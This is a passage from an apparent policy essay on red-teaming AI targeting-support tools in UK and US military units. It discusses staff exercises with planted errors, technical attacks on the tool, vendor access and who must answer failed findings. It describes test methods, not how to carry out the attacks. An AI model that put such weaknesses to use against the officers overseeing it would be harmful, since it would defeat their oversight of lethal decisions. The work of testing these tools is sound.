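The rules on training come closest to a staff exercise. The Ministry of Defence says it is essential for training to include unusual cases that stress the people and the AI together and force them back to older ways of working. But training is meant to improve officers, and a unit could complete it without anyone recording how many errors they missed. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which concerns civilian regulation, describes a similar choice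 between a checklist and a trial of whether people actually detect and override wrong outputs. The trial is much more expensive and needs people who know how to run experiments.

JSP 936 is weakest on whether the concept is a good idea. When the risk is major, it says teams should record why they chose AI over existing technology. But the Ministry of Defence also writes that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, though it is "much more likely" that a concept could be if people follow the process. This may be true of ethics and safety, but it doesn't help a commander judge whether striking 60 targets an hour will win the battle, and it makes arguing for dropping the concept slightly harder.

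The ministry also allows teams to argue that, where AI replaces human work, the risk is no greater than before. This argument needs care. Suppose officers working by hand approve ten pairings an hour and 5% are wrong, or 0.5 an hour. On the original assumptions, the cell with the tool approves about 55 an hour and 2% are wrong, or 1.2 an hour. The risk per strike has more than halved, but the number of wrong strikes has more than doubled. An analytic red team should ask which of these the division means by risk.

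The Ministry of Defence calls its requirements an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It published the directive as Part 1, and Part 2 contains the practical guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research project on military ethics, lists Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that was not public as of July 2025. Part 2 might contain something like red teaming.

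### Skills, secrecy, vendors and time

Few people can do this work, because trained analytic red teamers are scarce in the US Army and, as Bastian told AFCEA, training for assessing attacks on AI did not yet exist at scale. The two groups also rarely meet. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming for generative AI, lists unclear processes and limited collaboration among subject experts, red teamers and users as unresolved problems. A division could do a modest version of this work if a higher headquarters lent it, for a month, one trained analyst, one engineer and one person who knows how to run an experiment.

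The technical team may have found a weakness that most of the analysts lack the clearance to hear about, but the analysts usually need to know only its effect. They can change an assumption after being told that "someone with a clerk's access could move a friendly unit on the map for nine hours", which doesn't reveal how to do it. The planted errors must also stay secret from the officers, so at least one controller who knows about them should be able to stop the exercise if a false mission reaches a gun with live ammunition.

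Vendors may refuse to reveal how a model works or what data it learned from, so the best time to insist on access is before signing the contract. CNAS recommends contract terms that require companies to share their design methods and to say which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". The Ministry of Defence also advises its teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models, and to settle who owns the tests. In NGC2, companies also supply the shared data layer, and the Army has put Anduril in charge of it, with Palantir and Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align common data baseline*. A red team that wanted to know why an old record reached the screen might have to ask all three companies. If a vendor refuses access, the technical team can still attack the tool from outside, and the staff exercise doesn't need access to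 the model.

The sequence might take two months, mostly because the officers need to use the tool for some weeks before the exercise can tell the testers much. The technical team can work during those weeks. If the division is already fighting, it could use the quick techniques that the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre recommends under time pressure, start at a low rate, and raise it as results come in. After each retraining, the testers could retest only the claims about the tool, and test the officers again if its error rate or screen has changed.

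### Who must answer a finding

Each claim should have one person who must reply in writing if it fails. The developer would answer for the tool's accuracy, the chief of staff for the number of officers, and the commander for the objective. The UK already has part of this arrangement. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles. Such an officer could check that replies exist, but is too far from one division's targeting cell to judge whether they are good.

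CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use an AI decision support system, that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly. The staff exercise could serve as the practical part of that examination. The division could also decide in advance what happens if nobody replies to a failed claim by an agreed date. For instance, the cell could drop to 30 pairings an hour until somebody replies. Planners would then have a reason to read the finding, because ignoring it would have consequences for them.
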